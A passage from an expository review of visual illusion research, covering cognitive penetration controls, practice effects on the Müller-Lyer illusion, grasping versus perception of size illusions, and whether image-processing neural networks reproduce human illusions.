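| Testing only predictions that would confirm the theory | Recalling an unethical act makes a room look darker | The effect also appeared where a real change in the percept would have canceled out |
| Confusing perception with judgment | Throwing a heavy ball makes the target look farther away | Only people told to consider nonvisual factors gave larger distances |
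| Participants giving the answer they think the experimenter wants | A heavy backpack makes hills look steeper | The effect vanished when people were told that the backpack held monitoring equipment |
| Simple visual differences between the images | A Black face looks darker than a White face of equal average luminance | The difference remained in blurred pictures, even for viewers who thought both faces had the same race |
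| Shifts of attention | People can flip a Necker cube by changing their assumptions about it | The flips depend on which corner they attend to |
| Effects on memory and recognition | Words about morality are easier to see | Words about clothing show a similar advantage, because related words prime each other |

The room-brightness case shows how a control can separate what people see from what they report. In the original experiment, people recalled an ethical or unethical act and then rated the brightness of the room on a numerical scale. Those who had recalled an unethical act gave lower ratings. Firestone and Scholl repeated the experiment but had participants choose a patch of gray that matched the room instead of a number.

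Suppose guilt makes everything look 10% darker. A room with a brightness of 50 then looks like 45, but so does a gray patch with a brightness of 50. That patch still matches the room, so guilty and innocent participants should choose the same one. But people who had recalled an unethical act chose a darker patch. Seeing everything as darker can't explain this, so recalling the act must have changed their answers in some other way.

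The test assumes that guilt would darken the patches as much as the room. It would miss an effect limited to large surroundings, though the original claim was broader.

These controls are persuasive for the effects they tested, but they cover only a small fraction of the 175 papers. Firestone and Scholl acknowledge that they have the fewest test cases for the attention pitfall, and that attention may sometimes shape what people see in richer ways than by selecting where they look.

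Their thesis is also consistent with vision changing through experience. For example, people tend to see a familiar outline, such as a woman's profile, as an object in front of a background. The tendency disappears when the outline is upside down, even if viewers know what it is. Firestone and Scholl attribute the tendency to greater sensitivity to familiar contours rather than to knowledge. By the same reasoning, if practice weakened the Müller-Lyer illusion, that would not show that beliefs affect vision.

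### Gray bananas

Memory color is one of the better candidates for an effect of knowledge on perception. In 2006, Thorsten Hansen and colleagues asked people to adjust a picture of a banana until it looked gray. People made it slightly blue, as if to cancel a yellow tint that came from knowing that bananas are yellow.

Firestone and Scholl point out that the reported effect is well above the smallest color difference people can detect, so anyone looking at a gray picture of a banana should see some yellow in it. They predict that readers won't. The Müller-Lyer illusion, by contrast, is obvious at a glance. In 2019 J. J. Valenti and Firestone showed people three objects and asked them to find the one with a different color. The colors were chosen so that people should have picked the wrong object if memory tinted what they saw. People mostly picked the object whose color really was different.

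Even if a gray picture of a banana really does look tinted, the tint might not come from a belief. People have seen thousands of yellow bananas, and their visual systems could have linked the shape to the color without using anything people know about fruit. A better test would be to tell people that an unfamiliar object is usually yellow and see whether a gray picture of it immediately looks tinted.

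### Beliefs that are outweighed

Predictive processing, a theory associated with the philosophers Andy Clark and Jakob Hohwy, contradicts step 3 of Fodor's argument. It describes the brain as a series of levels, each predicting the activity of the level below. When a prediction and a signal conflict, the more precise one has more influence. On this view, the belief that the lines are equal does reach the visual system, but strong low-level priors outweigh it.

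The formula for perceived speed can illustrate this. Suppose that a low level of the visual system estimates that one line is 16.5% longer, with an uncertainty of 2 percentage points. The belief reaches that level as a vague prediction of no difference, with an uncertainty of 10 points. The combined estimate is

16.5 × 10² / (10² + 2²) ≈ 15.9%.

The belief has weakened the illusion by 0.6 points, which is too little for anyone to notice.

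Someone who has just measured the lines, however, is almost certain that they are equal. If the visual system used that belief with an uncertainty of only 0.5 points, the combined estimate would be about 1% and the illusion would nearly disappear. Supporters of predictive processing therefore have to explain why a confident belief becomes a vague prediction. They can say that a belief about lines on paper implies little about the detailed signals at lower levels. That is plausible, but a visual system that gives well-founded beliefs so little weight is hard to distinguish from Fodor's module. Researchers could test the two views against each other if they could make the low-level estimate less certain. The belief should then noticeably weaken the illusion if predictive processing is right, and still have no effect if Fodor is right.

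### Immediate and long-term effects

McCauley and Henrich distinguish immediate ("synchronic") penetration, in which a new belief or experience changes the percept within seconds, from long-term ("diachronic") penetration, in which the change takes weeks or more. They knew of no evidence that the Müller-Lyer illusion is open to immediate penetration, and Churchland had never claimed that it was. He thought people have to learn to see in new ways, which takes time.

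Churchland's best example was a set of experiments in which people wore lenses that turned the world upside down. After a couple of weeks, the wearers saw and moved about more or less normally. Fodor accepted this as long-term penetration but considered it a special case, because the link between vision and movement has to be flexible enough to readjust constantly as the body grows.

The long-term kind can also happen in two ways, because people may learn a theory or may just see more things. A belief changes a percept only in the first case. McCauley and Henrich argue that Fodor needs to rule out most of the second as well, because otherwise observers with different visual histories might disagree about what they see.

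McCauley and Henrich's evidence was the cross-cultural data that Segall and colleagues collected, which now look much less reliable. They also concede that those data concern the first 20 years of life and don't show that an adult's visual system can change. Practice experiments test this directly in adults.

### A thousand trials with the same figure

Charles Judd reported the first systematic experiment in *Practice and its effects on the perception of illusions* (1902). He and one other observer judged a Müller-Lyer figure a set number of times each day, without learning how large their errors were. *Stimulus Determinants of the Müller-Lyer Illusion and its Decrement* (Dewar, 1965) reviews this work and the many experiments that followed, including a 1908 study by Carl Seashore and colleagues and a 1950 study by the Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler and J. Fishback.

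| Study | Practice | Feedback on errors | Decline | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judd | Nearly 1,000 trials, two people | None | To zero | Nearly full strength when Judd reversed the figure, then a faster decline |
| Seashore and colleagues | 40 trials a day for 12 to 35 days | With and without | Easier with feedback | Full strength two years later in two people |
| Köhler and Fishback | Repeated trials, few people | None | To zero, and beyond it in some people | The illusion returned when they turned the figure by 180 degrees |

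The effect of practice wears off. In 1962 the psychologist Paul Mountjoy found that the illusion had partly returned after 48 hours and fully returned after six months.

Practice doesn't always weaken the Müller-Lyer illusion. Parker (1962), in *Destruction of the Müller-Lyer Illusion as a Function of Procedure and Pretraining*, found that the decline may depend on how the experimenter sets the figure before each adjustment. Dewar describes related work in which the illusion declined only if the adjustable line started too short, or varied randomly between too short and too long. When the line always started too long or exactly equal, the illusion didn't decline over 96 trials. At least two other experiments from this period found no overall decline. Some of what researchers measured may therefore have been a change in how people adjusted the line.

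Köhler and Fishback argued that the decline was not learning, because it happened without feedback, disappeared when the figure was turned, and left some people with an illusion in the opposite direction. They proposed instead that looking at a figure alters the brain tissue that responds to it, a process they called satiation. The alteration would build up fastest inside the angle of each pair of fins and push the perceived position of the fins away from that area, which would shrink the illusion. They reported that just staring at the figure halved the illusion.

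Later results contradicted this theory. Turning the figure on alternate trials should have balanced the satiation and prevented any decline, but in a 1959 experiment the illusion declined substantially anyway. The theory also held that satiation worked through electric currents in the visual cortex. Researchers laid gold foil on the visual cortex of monkeys and inserted mica plates into that of cats, which should have disrupted such currents, but the animals could still tell apart the shapes they had learned. Researchers also disagreed about how to schedule practice. Parker notes that Köhler and Fishback found spaced trials more effective, as earlier researchers had, whereas Mountjoy found the opposite.

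### A corrected answer or a narrower focus

Practice could reduce errors in at least three ways. The lines may come to look more equal, people may learn to correct for an unchanged percept, or they may attend more closely to the lines and less to the fins.

In a 1965 experiment, Mountjoy told one group how the illusion works, described the opposite effect to a second group, and told a third nothing. The correctly informed group's errors fell almost to zero in fewer than 25 trials, the uninformed group improved less, and the misinformed group did not improve. If the explanation had changed what people saw, the result would refute Fodor. A simpler reading is that people knew which way they were wrong and adjusted their settings. However, in several experiments Mountjoy found no relation between what participants already knew about the illusion and whether they improved.

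An experiment by Day in 1962 supports the idea that people learn to correct for the illusion. People who tried to make the lines physically equal improved over 50 trials, but those who tried to make them *look* equal did not. Dewar finds this hard to reconcile with the many studies in which people improved while judging appearance. Participants may not always keep the two tasks separate.

Learning to correct length judgments can't fully explain why the Müller-Lyer illusion weakens. In a Japanese experiment from 1952, people spent 12 to 20 minutes looking for small dots that appeared on different parts of the figure. The illusion was weaker afterwards, even though they had made no length judgments during that time and so had no chance to practice a correction. It did not weaken when people looked for dots only where the fins meet the line.

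Judd's result with the reversed figure also counts against the simplest explanation of the improvement, that people learned to shift their setting by a fixed distance in one direction. Suppose the illusion makes a person set the dividing point 8 mm too far to the right, and the person learns to move it 8 mm back to the left. On the reversed figure, the illusion would shift the setting 8 mm to the left and the habit would add another 8 mm, doubling the error. Judd found that the error instead returned roughly to its original size, though people could have noticed the reversal and dropped the habit. Cerni, in *The Effect of Practice on the Reduction of the Muller-Lyer Illusion*, reports that Judd credited the decline in the illusion to a more objective attitude toward the two halves of the figure, and that he called his own method "somewhat irregular".

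Several results suggest that attention helps explain the effect of practice. Judd's photographs of eye movements showed that practiced observers looked mainly where the fins join the line. In 1904 Vittorio Benussi greatly reduced the illusion by telling people to concentrate on the line, and a better-controlled experiment in 1961 gave similar results. People whose errors declined also tended to say the task had tired them, while those who did not improve said it took little effort.

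Closer attention to the line might also change how long it looks. In the earlier averaging example, outward fins made a 100 mm line look 114 mm long. If attention halved the fins' influence, the line would look 107 mm long, even though no belief about its length had entered the calculation. This explanation is compatible with Fodor's argument, and it fits the practice data better than a permanent change in vision does, because the illusion comes back within months.

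None of these experiments used a task in which deliberately correcting for the illusion would be useless. Manning and colleagues later designed such a task for children. The earlier experiments lacked one, so the size of any change in the percept is unknown.

### Whether practice carries over to other figures

If practice teaches a better way of attending, rather than a correction for one drawing, it should also help with other drawings. Judd found that, after at least 750 trials, practice on a figure with fins at 45 degrees carried over to one with fins at 90 degrees, and the reverse. It also carried over to figures with longer fins and to rotated figures, although the illusion at first returned when the figure was rotated. In other experiments, practice with circles or vertical lines in place of the fins weakened the ordinary Müller-Lyer illusion. Practice by touch also reduced the visual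 illusion, and practice by sight reduced the illusion felt by touch.

Dewar tested whether practice on one figure carries over to another by training some people on a figure with a 60-degree angle between the fins and others on one with a 120-degree angle. The 60-degree group then had a smaller illusion on the 120-degree figure than the group that had trained on it. Dewar took this as evidence that people learn to direct their attention, because the narrower angle makes it harder to isolate the line.

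A learned correction could produce the same result. The illusion is stronger with a narrow angle, so people trained on that angle may learn a larger correction. For example, if they learn to subtract 10 percentage points and people trained on the wide angle learn to subtract 4, a 12% illusion on the wide-angled figure would fall to 2% in the first group and 8% in the second. Dewar's experiment shows that practice transfers, but not what people learned.

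Stanley Coren and Joan Girgus continued this work in the 1970s. They found that the decline carried over better between figures that people considered similar. They also used practice to sort the causes of an illusion, attributing the part that declined to how people process the figure and the part that remained to the optics and wiring of the visual system. This division is a reasonable starting point, but it is accurate only if practice can't change the wiring and has removed everything else.

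### Experts in reading medical images

Radiologists spend years judging small details in complicated surroundings, so testing them can show whether long practice on other images protects against illusions. In *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions*, Wincza, Hartley and colleagues (2025) compared 44 radiologists, trainee radiologists and reporting radiographers with 107 students. The experts had an average of 12 years' experience. Everyone completed 24 trials with each of four illusions, choosing the larger or longer of two shapes. They were told to go by their first impression.

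In 20 of the 24 trials, the illusion favored the wrong answer. The true difference varied from 2% to 18% for the Ebbinghaus figure and from 4% to 36% for the Ponzo and Müller-Lyer figures.

| Illusion | Experts correct | Students correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ebbinghaus | 49% | 29% |
| Ponzo | 61% | 52% |
| Müller-Lyer, differences of 28% and 36% | 96% | 87% |

The Ebbinghaus scores correspond to an illusion of roughly 10% in the experts and 14% in the students, assuming that people usually answer wrongly at the smallest differences and correctly at the largest. The illusion was weaker in the experts but still substantial. On the Müller-Lyer figure, the experts did better than the students only when the lines differed by more than 20%. Those were the easiest trials, so the advantage could reflect fewer careless answers.

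The experts had no advantage on the fourth figure, the Shepard tabletops, in which two identical tabletops drawn at different angles seem to have different shapes. Wincza and colleagues suggest that radiologists learn to ignore irrelevant surroundings, which wouldn't help here because the figure has no separate inducer to ignore. They also note that radiologists get immediate feedback when they measure a blood vessel or tumor with their software's calipers.

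The difference between the groups is more certain than its link to training. Neither years of experience nor the number of images viewed per day predicted how well an expert did, although the benefit of practice could level off early. Resistance to illusions might also be more common among people who choose radiology. Wincza and colleagues checked this by comparing 12 radiography students with 12 psychology students and found no significant difference, but a real difference could easily go undetected in groups this small. Testing the same people before and after training would separate the two explanations. Radiologists are no faster than other people at finding Wally in a crowded picture, which suggests that their other visual skills do not transfer.

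### How far this resembles retraining a classifier

Engineers can retrain a classifier on adversarial examples paired with the correct labels, which changes the network's weights and therefore its answers. This training protects best against perturbations like those it used, and often much less against other kinds. The Müller-Lyer illusion weakens with practice, and this effect also transfers best to figures that people find similar to the practiced ones.

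With practice, people can get better at judging an illusion without being told the right answer. Their improvement fades within months, whereas a retrained network keeps its new weights until someone changes them. Retraining also changes how the network processes the image, while practice may change only where people direct their attention and how they correct their answers.

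## Whether size illusions fool the grasping hand

The two discs in an Ebbinghaus figure look unequal even to people who know they are the same size. If the discs are real objects, people can also pick one up, and their fingers must open by a suitable amount as they reach for it. A 1995 experiment suggested that the fingers open to suit the disc's real size even when it looks larger or smaller. If so, the illusion affects conscious perception but not the visual control of movement.

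### The two-pathway theory

Signals leave the brain's early visual areas along two main routes, the dorsal (upper) and the ventral (lower). In 1982 Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin proposed that the dorsal route locates objects and the ventral route recognizes them. Melvyn Goodale and David Milner reinterpreted this division in 1992, and their *Two visual systems re-viewed* (2008) calls the dorsal function "vision for action" and the ventral function "vision for perception".

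*Grasping Visual Illusions* (Franz, Gegenfurtner and colleagues, 2000) summarizes the reasons for such a split. Reaching requires fast, precise information about where an object is relative to the hand, and this information soon goes out of date. Recognition can be slower and less precise, but it has to relate the object to its surroundings and keep a longer record. Evidence from some patients with brain damage also fits the theory. One patient, D.F., did badly at judging objects by eye but reached for them almost normally. People with optic ataxia recognize objects but cannot use vision to guide their hands. Researchers dispute what these cases show, which makes experiments with healthy people more important.

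The Ebbinghaus illusion depends on a disc's surroundings. If the dorsal pathway is unaffected by them, the illusion should change the size people report but not how far they open their hand to grasp the disc.

To test this, experimenters attach small markers to the thumb and index finger and record their positions, often 200 times a second. During a reach, the fingers open wider than the object and then close on it. The widest opening increases linearly with the object's size and comes about three-quarters of the way through the movement, before any contact, so it reflects visual information about size. In many experiments, people wear glasses that turn opaque once the hand starts moving, so they can't correct their grip by watching their hand.

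### The 1995 experiment and its critics

Aglioti, DeSouza and Goodale (1995), in *Size-contrast illusions deceive the eye but not the hand*, put real discs in the centers of two side-by-side Ebbinghaus figures. They first measured how much the discs had to differ in size for each of 14 people to see them as equal. In the main task, the discs were either equal but looked different, or different but looked equal. Half of the participants picked up the left disc if the two looked the same and the right disc if they looked different, and the others followed the opposite rule. Each choice therefore showed whether the discs looked the same to the person just before they reached.

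The illusion changed judgments by 2.5 mm and grip opening by 1.6 mm. Aglioti and colleagues concluded that the disc's true size largely determined the grip. Later writers often cite the experiment as evidence that grasping is immune to the illusion, but *How prism adaptation reveals the distinct use of size and positions* points out that the effect on grip was about 65% of the effect on perception.

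Franz and colleagues objected that the two tasks were not matched. In the judgment task, people compared two discs that the illusion distorted in opposite directions, but they grasped only one disc at a time. Comparing two Ebbinghaus figures directly produces an illusion about 50% larger than the sum of the effects measured for each figure separately. Correcting for this by dividing the 2.5 mm effect on judgment by 1.5 gives about 1.7 mm, almost the same as the effect on grip.

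They then matched the tasks by showing 26 people one figure at a time. The participants either grasped the disc or adjusted a circle on a screen to match it, and the illusion affected both responses equally.

### Correcting for the slope

Even with matched tasks, a millimeter of grip opening may not correspond to a millimeter of apparent size. Researchers measure how much each response changes when the object really grows by 1 mm. This number is the slope of the response, and dividing an illusion's effect by it gives the change in apparent size:

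apparent change = measured effect / slope.

Suppose an illusion widens the grip by 1.0 mm and the slope is 0.8. The apparent change in size is 1.0 / 0.8 = 1.25 mm. Suppose the same people also estimate how large the disc looks by holding their finger and thumb apart. If the illusion changes this estimate by 2.0 mm and the slope is 1.6, the apparent change is also 2.0 / 1.6 = 1.25 mm. Without dividing by the slopes, the illusion would seem to affect the estimate twice as much as the grasp.

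Haffenden and Goodale (1998), in *The Effect of Pictorial Illusion on Prehension and Perception*, compared grasps with finger-and-thumb estimates. The slope of those estimates was about 1.6.

### The four-laboratory replication

Goodale's group suggested that the effects on grip might instead arise because people treat the circles as obstacles. In the usual figure, the fingers fit between the disc and the large circles, but the small circles are too close to the disc. People might open their hand wider to reach around the small circles, which would look like an effect of the illusion. Goodale reported that the effect on grip disappeared when the gaps were equal.

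Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues (2016), in *The functional subdivision of the visual brain*, tested this explanation with 144 people in four laboratories. Reviewers had approved the plan before the researchers collected any data. The discs measured 28, 30 or 32 mm, and the researchers varied the size of the circles and the gap separately:

| Circles around the disc | Gap | Average grip opening |
|---|---|---|
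| Small | 3–5 mm | 69.12 mm |
| Small | 11–13 mm | 68.53 mm |
| Large | 3–5 mm | 68.03 mm |
| Large | 11–13 mm | 67.97 mm |

If the circles acted as obstacles, people should have opened their hand wider for large circles with a narrow gap than for small circles with a wide gap. Instead, they opened it 0.5 mm wider for the small circles, as the illusion predicts.

The usual comparison, between small circles close to the disc and large circles far from it, gives an effect on grip of 1.15 mm. The slope for grasping was 0.92, so this corresponds to an apparent change in disc size of 1.25 mm, or about 4% of a 30 mm disc. Mazuz and colleagues measured a far larger effect, 44%, with their online version of the figure. After slope correction, the effect on grip did not differ detectably from the effect on any of three perceptual measures.

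Kopiske and colleagues also chose, for each person, two discs that looked about equal in different surroundings. The disc among large circles was on average 3.9% larger. If grip followed real size, it should have differed between the discs by the full 3.9%, but after slope correction the difference was only 1.0%. People still judged the larger disc to be about 1% larger, so their grip agreed closely with perceived size.

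Timing doesn't explain why grip followed the illusion in Kopiske and colleagues' experiment, because they left the disc visible until the hand had moved 20 mm. Westwood and Goodale (2003), in *Perceptual illusion and the real-time control of action*, had found that the illusion affected grip only if they hid the disc before the movement began, which would force people to rely on memory.

### One figure or two

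Robert Whitwell and Goodale replied that only a display with two Ebbinghaus figures can test the theory. Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues answered in *Do visual illusions affect grasping?* (2016) that Whitwell and Goodale had accepted that a single figure affects grip and perception equally and that obstacles do not explain this. Whitwell and Goodale considered Haffenden and Goodale's two-figure experiment the best test, and calculated that the illusion was much larger in its finger-and-thumb estimates than in its grasps, even after slope correction.

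Kopiske and colleagues objected that Goodale's group had itself used single figures in 2001 to argue that grasping resists the illusion. The two perceptual measures in the 1998 experiment also disagreed, with an illusion of about 4.7 mm in the corrected estimates but only 2.4 mm when people matched the discs by eye. Their strongest point is that if the dorsal pathway ignores surroundings, it should ignore one ring of circles as well as two.

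Whitwell, Garach and colleagues later repeated the two-figure experiment with 24 participants, tracking their eyes as well as their hands (*Looking at the Ebbinghaus illusion*, 2023). The discs had to differ by an average of 2.6 mm to look equal. The illusion was similar when participants estimated a disc's size with finger and thumb, but it had no measurable effect on their grip when they reached for the disc, even after slope correction.

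They also tested whether people grasp more accurately because they look mainly at the disc they are reaching for. If so, people making estimates should have looked back and forth between the discs more, but they spent a larger share of the time looking at the chosen disc than people about to grasp it did.

Franz's objection doesn't explain this result. If direct comparison inflated the 2.6 mm illusion by half, grip should still have changed by about 1.7 mm. But grip did change in both earlier experiments with two figures, by 1.6 mm in 1995 and 1.0 mm in 1998, so finding no effect at all on grip is unusual. There is strong evidence that a single Ebbinghaus figure affects grasping, but the experiments with two figures have small samples and conflicting results.

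### When grip and judgment go opposite ways

The Ponzo illusion provides better evidence that grasping can resist an illusion. In *A Double Dissociation Between Action and Perception*, Ganel, Tanzer and Goodale (2008) placed two objects of slightly different length in a version of the figure so that the longer one looked shorter. People still opened their hand wider for the longer object.

In a similar experiment with larger objects, people reached with both hands. *A double dissociation between action and perception in bimanual grasping* (2020) reports that they spread their hands 253 mm apart for the shorter object and 260 mm for the longer one, which looked shorter. People who only showed how long the objects looked held their hands 215 mm apart for the shorter object and 205 mm for the longer one.

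Perception and grasping can give opposite results even when an illusion affects both. Suppose one object is 2 mm longer than another, and the illusion reduces its relative size by 3 mm in perception but by only 1 mm in grasping. The longer object then looks 1 mm shorter than the other, but the hand opens as if the object were 1 mm longer. This result shows that the illusion affects grasping less than perception. Kopiske and colleagues made this point about the method and added that any comparison still depends on how well the tasks match.

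A smaller effect on grip also doesn't mean that the hand receives more precise information about size. In 2019 Frederic Göhringer and colleagues found that grasping distinguishes between object sizes less accurately than perception does. In a 2026 correction that did not change this conclusion, Göhringer, Löhr-Limpens and colleagues report that in one experiment people opened their hand to 70.1 mm for the smaller object and 70.9 mm for the larger one. They found no sign that this difference depended on whether people had judged the sizes correctly. This may reflect a separate size estimate for grasping, but the wrong judgments may also have come from errors that arose after vision had estimated the size.

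### Positions instead of size

Jeroen Smeets and Eli Brenner question whether the brain uses size to control a grasp. In *10 Years of Illusions* (2006), they argue that the 1995 experiment does not firmly support the existence of two visual systems. In their view, the brain selects one point on the object for the thumb and another for the finger, then moves each digit to its point. These two movements determine how far the hand opens.

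For example, suppose an object's ends are at 0 and 60 mm along a table, and an illusion makes the object look 66 mm long without changing where either end appears to be. The thumb goes to 0 and the finger to 60 mm, so the person grasps the object correctly without using the mistaken length.

Smeets, Kleijn and colleagues (2020), in *Why some size illusions affect grip aperture*, tested the rival idea that people use size to grasp small objects and positions to grasp large ones. That would have explained why the Ebbinghaus illusion, usually studied with small discs, affects grip when many other illusions don't. They used a version of the diagonal illusion, which changed judgments by about 10% but did not affect grip at any object size tested. They concluded that the Ebbinghaus figure is unusual because it also shifts the perceived positions of the disc's edges.

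The Müller-Lyer illusion also affects grasping, which fits this view if the fins make people misplace the ends of the line. But the explanation is convincing only if researchers measure the perceived positions separately, for example by having people point to one edge of a disc. Otherwise they could explain any effect on grip by inferring a shift in position. The theory has also become harder to test because, according to *Grasping tiny objects* (2024), Smeets and colleagues now suggest that people may use size when they can't see where one or both digits will touch the object.

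### Effects of touch

The sense of touch may explain some of the disagreement, because people need to know the size and posture of their hand to open it correctly. Bruno and Uccelli (2024), in *Perception—Action dissociations depend on factors that affect multisensory processing*, studied the Uznadze illusion, in which a ball seems smaller after a larger ball and larger after a smaller one. Ten people, including the two researchers, looked at or felt a first ball, which was either in the test ball's position or off to the side. They then grasped a 45 mm test ball with the right hand and showed its size with the left.

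| First ball | Effect on the size shown | Effect on grip |
|---|---|---|
| Seen, same place | Usual illusion | Usual illusion |
| Seen, to the side | None | None |
| Felt, same place | Usual illusion | None |
| Felt, to the side | Usual illusion | Reversed |

Bruno and Uccelli suggest that feeling a large ball makes the brain treat the hand as smaller, so the person opens it wider for the next object. They did not test this by directly changing the perceived size of the hand, but they found much the same pattern for felt balls in ten more people. In those conditions, grip and reported size differed even though nobody had seen the first ball, so such a difference is not enough to show that there are two visual pathways.

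### Where the error would lie

If an illusion changes how large an object looks but not how people grasp it, the error is confined to one use of the visual signal. In a comparable artificial network with one output that names an object and another that guides a robot's gripper, a perturbation would change the name but not the grip. If the illusion also affects grasping, the error probably arises before the two uses separate or in an estimate that both rely on.

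The single Ebbinghaus figure seems to produce an error that judgments and grasps share. This counts against the claim that the dorsal pathway is immune to context, but it doesn't refute the idea of two pathways, because an illusion that arises before they divide would affect both. The Ponzo and diagonal illusions seem to affect judgments more than grasps. The hollow-face illusion can also leave movements unaffected. When people quickly flick small targets off the hollow mask, their fingers go to the targets' real positions.

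In Goodale and Milner's theory, a correct grasp means the brain has an accurate estimate of the object's size that the person is not conscious of. In Smeets and Brenner's theory, the brain may have accurate positions for the object's two ends but no accurate estimate of its size. Since the length could be calculated from those positions, the illusion would be a failure to use information the visual system already had.

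## Illusions in artificial networks that process images

Someone who grasps a disc correctly can still say that it looks too large. Most networks that process images can't report how anything looks, so researchers need another way to decide whether a network has an illusion. A workable definition is that a network has an illusion if its output or internal representation shifts in the same direction as people's judgments and doesn't shift for the control image. This definition doesn't require the network to experience anything.

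### The readout problem

An image classifier outputs probabilities for categories such as "cat", but none for "longer line". To test it on the Müller-Lyer figure, researchers have to add a readout, a rule that turns the network's internal activity into an estimate of length. They can fit the readout to plain lines and then apply it to lines with fins. The result depends on the readout as well as the network.

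Suppose the readout estimates length from the number of dark pixels in the image, which works perfectly for plain lines of equal thickness. A line 100 pixels long and 3 pixels thick has 300 dark pixels. Four fins, each 20 pixels long and 3 pixels thick, add another 240, so the readout gives a length of 180 pixels. It gives the same length whether the fins point outward or fold back over the line, but people see the line as longer in the first case and shorter in the second. A researcher who tested only outward fins would wrongly conclude that the network has a very large Müller-Lyer illusion.

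Looking only at a network's output can miss a signal inside it. In *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, Ranka and Chopra (2026) studied networks that remove noise from pictures. They compared the networks' activity for the two regions in each of 35 color illusions, where the regions are identical but look different to people. In their main network, the difference in activity was largest in the narrow middle layers, where it was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large as in matched pictures without the misleading surroundings. They then copied the activity produced by the illusion into the network while it processed the matched picture. The output did not measurably change in any of the four networks they tested this way. They call such signals "perceptual phantoms".

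These phantoms only partly meet the definition of an illusion. The main measure was the size of the internal difference, regardless of direction, so it can't show that the network's code shifted the way human judgments do. The network's activity followed a model of human brightness perception for some grayscale figures, but not for the color illusions, which that model isn't designed for. The researchers also acknowledge that 35 pictures were too few to compare firmly with the matched controls.

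### Lightness and color

A network's response is easier to read when its output is a picture, because researchers can measure the gray of each patch directly. In 2019 Alex Gomez-Villa and colleagues trained networks to remove noise or blur from photographs and then gave them brightness and color illusions. Patches that were identical in the original images often differed in the networks' output, in the same direction that people see.

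A simple filter can produce this effect. Suppose a network sharpens a picture by multiplying each patch's brightness by 1.2 and subtracting 0.2 times the brightness of its surroundings. A gray patch of 0.5 then becomes

1.2 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.4 on white, and 1.2 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0 = 0.6 on black.

The filter outputs a darker value for the patch on white, which also looks darker to people. In the control image, where the background is 0.5, the patch stays at 0.5. The filter contains no information about lamps, shadows or paint.

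In 2020 the same group found that its simpler networks had learned roughly this kind of filter, which compares a point with its surroundings. But some of the networks' illusions differed from human ones, and deeper, more flexible networks could be worse at reproducing what people see.

More recently, researchers have trained networks on tasks closer to those that theories assign to human vision. *A deep convolutional neural network trained for lightness constancy is susceptible to lightness illusions* (2025) describes a network that learned to estimate the reflectance of surfaces in computer-generated scenes. Its errors matched those of human observers on most of the lightness illusions tested, but not on White's illusion or the checkerboard illusion. In those two illusions, a gray looks more like its immediate neighbors instead of less like them. The small networks that Corney and Lotto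 trained did show White's illusion once their training scenes were three-dimensional, so learning reflectance from solid objects does not always produce the illusion.

Saha, Konkle and Alvarez (2026), in *A Unified Account of Lightness Illusions via Edge-Based Reconstruction of Natural Images*, propose that lightness illusions don't require estimating reflectance. They trained networks to rebuild photographs from their edges alone. This resembles filling-in, the idea that the brain registers mainly the contrast at borders and then works out the surfaces between them. Filling-in explains the Cornsweet illusion, in which two areas of equal gray meet at a border that is darker on one side and lighter on the other. Each side fades back to that gray so gradually that an edge detector registers only the sharp step at the border. A system that fills in each side from that step therefore makes one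 whole area darker than the other.

The networks also reproduced more complicated illusions that researchers had explained by assuming the brain works out the lighting and the three-dimensional scene. In one, identical discs can look black or white when seen behind light or dark haze. For an earlier conference abstract, *Evaluating the Role of Edge-to-Surface Reconstruction*, Saha and Alvarez (2024) had 59 people match the brightness of such discs and found that a network's errors agreed with theirs. The method worked when edges were present and the same side of the border was darker all the way around the surface. Filling-in from edges is therefore enough to produce these illusions, but in people they might still come from estimating the lighting.

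Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise in many small steps, can show similar shifts. Such a model can also be run in reverse, gradually turning a picture into noise. In *The Art of Deception*, Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with Stable Diffusion and measured the picture at intermediate steps. They started with two identical gray squares, one on white and one on black. Over the first 20 steps, the square on white became darker than the one on black.

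The researchers then tested 22,366 grayscale illusions, counting a response as human-like if the region that people see as darker came out dark enough. After ten steps, the model scored 100% with the loosest threshold and 84% with the strictest. The loosest threshold is a weak test, because the part of Stable Diffusion that only compresses and restores pictures scored 73%. The strictest is a better test, but a method that darkened every picture could also pass it. Testing the same figures without the elements that cause the illusion would rule that out.

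Ranka and Chopra suggest another explanation for these results. The added noise may destroy the surroundings faster than the target, which would change the target's measured brightness without any human-like process inside the model.

### The rotating snakes and PredNet

PredNet is a network that learns to predict the next frame of a video. In 2018 Eiji Watanabe and colleagues trained it on videos filmed by moving people and then showed it still pictures of the rotating snakes. Its predicted frames contained rotation in the direction that people see, and control pictures that look still to people produced no motion. It therefore met both parts of the definition. Because PredNet works by comparing predictions with input, the result suggested that the human illusion might also come from prediction.

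O. R. Kirubeswaran and Katherine Storrs reproduced the result in 2023, but not consistently. They trained ten copies of PredNet on the same videos, and the copies differed widely in whether they predicted the illusory motion. None predicted motion for gray versions of the figure, which people still see as turning. The researchers also searched the original network for simple response delays of the kind that could explain the human illusion, and found none. PredNet therefore appears to predict motion in this figure for a different reason than people see it.

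### Classifiers and illusory contours

In 2018 Nicholas Baker and colleagues reported that image classifiers do not perceive illusory contours, such as the edges of the Kanizsa triangle. These classifiers are usually feedforward, meaning that signals pass from the image to the answer without returning to earlier layers. In the brain, later visual areas also send signals back to earlier ones.

Pang, Biggs O'May and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours in a recurrent neural network*, added such feedback. In their network, later layers predict the activity of earlier ones, and the prediction errors repeatedly correct both. The experiment had three stages:

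1. The network learned to reconstruct natural photographs.
2. It learned to tell real squares from sets of notched discs turned at random.
3. The researchers tested it on notched discs that form a Kanizsa square.

The network with feedback classified more of the Kanizsa figures as squares than networks without feedback did. That alone could be a readout error, because the real corners in the notched discs might be enough to produce the answer "square". The researchers therefore examined the picture that the feedback reconstructed. The area inside the illusory square was brighter than its surroundings, as it looks to people, although the two were equally bright in the original figure. The effect depended on both feedback and earlier training on natural photographs.

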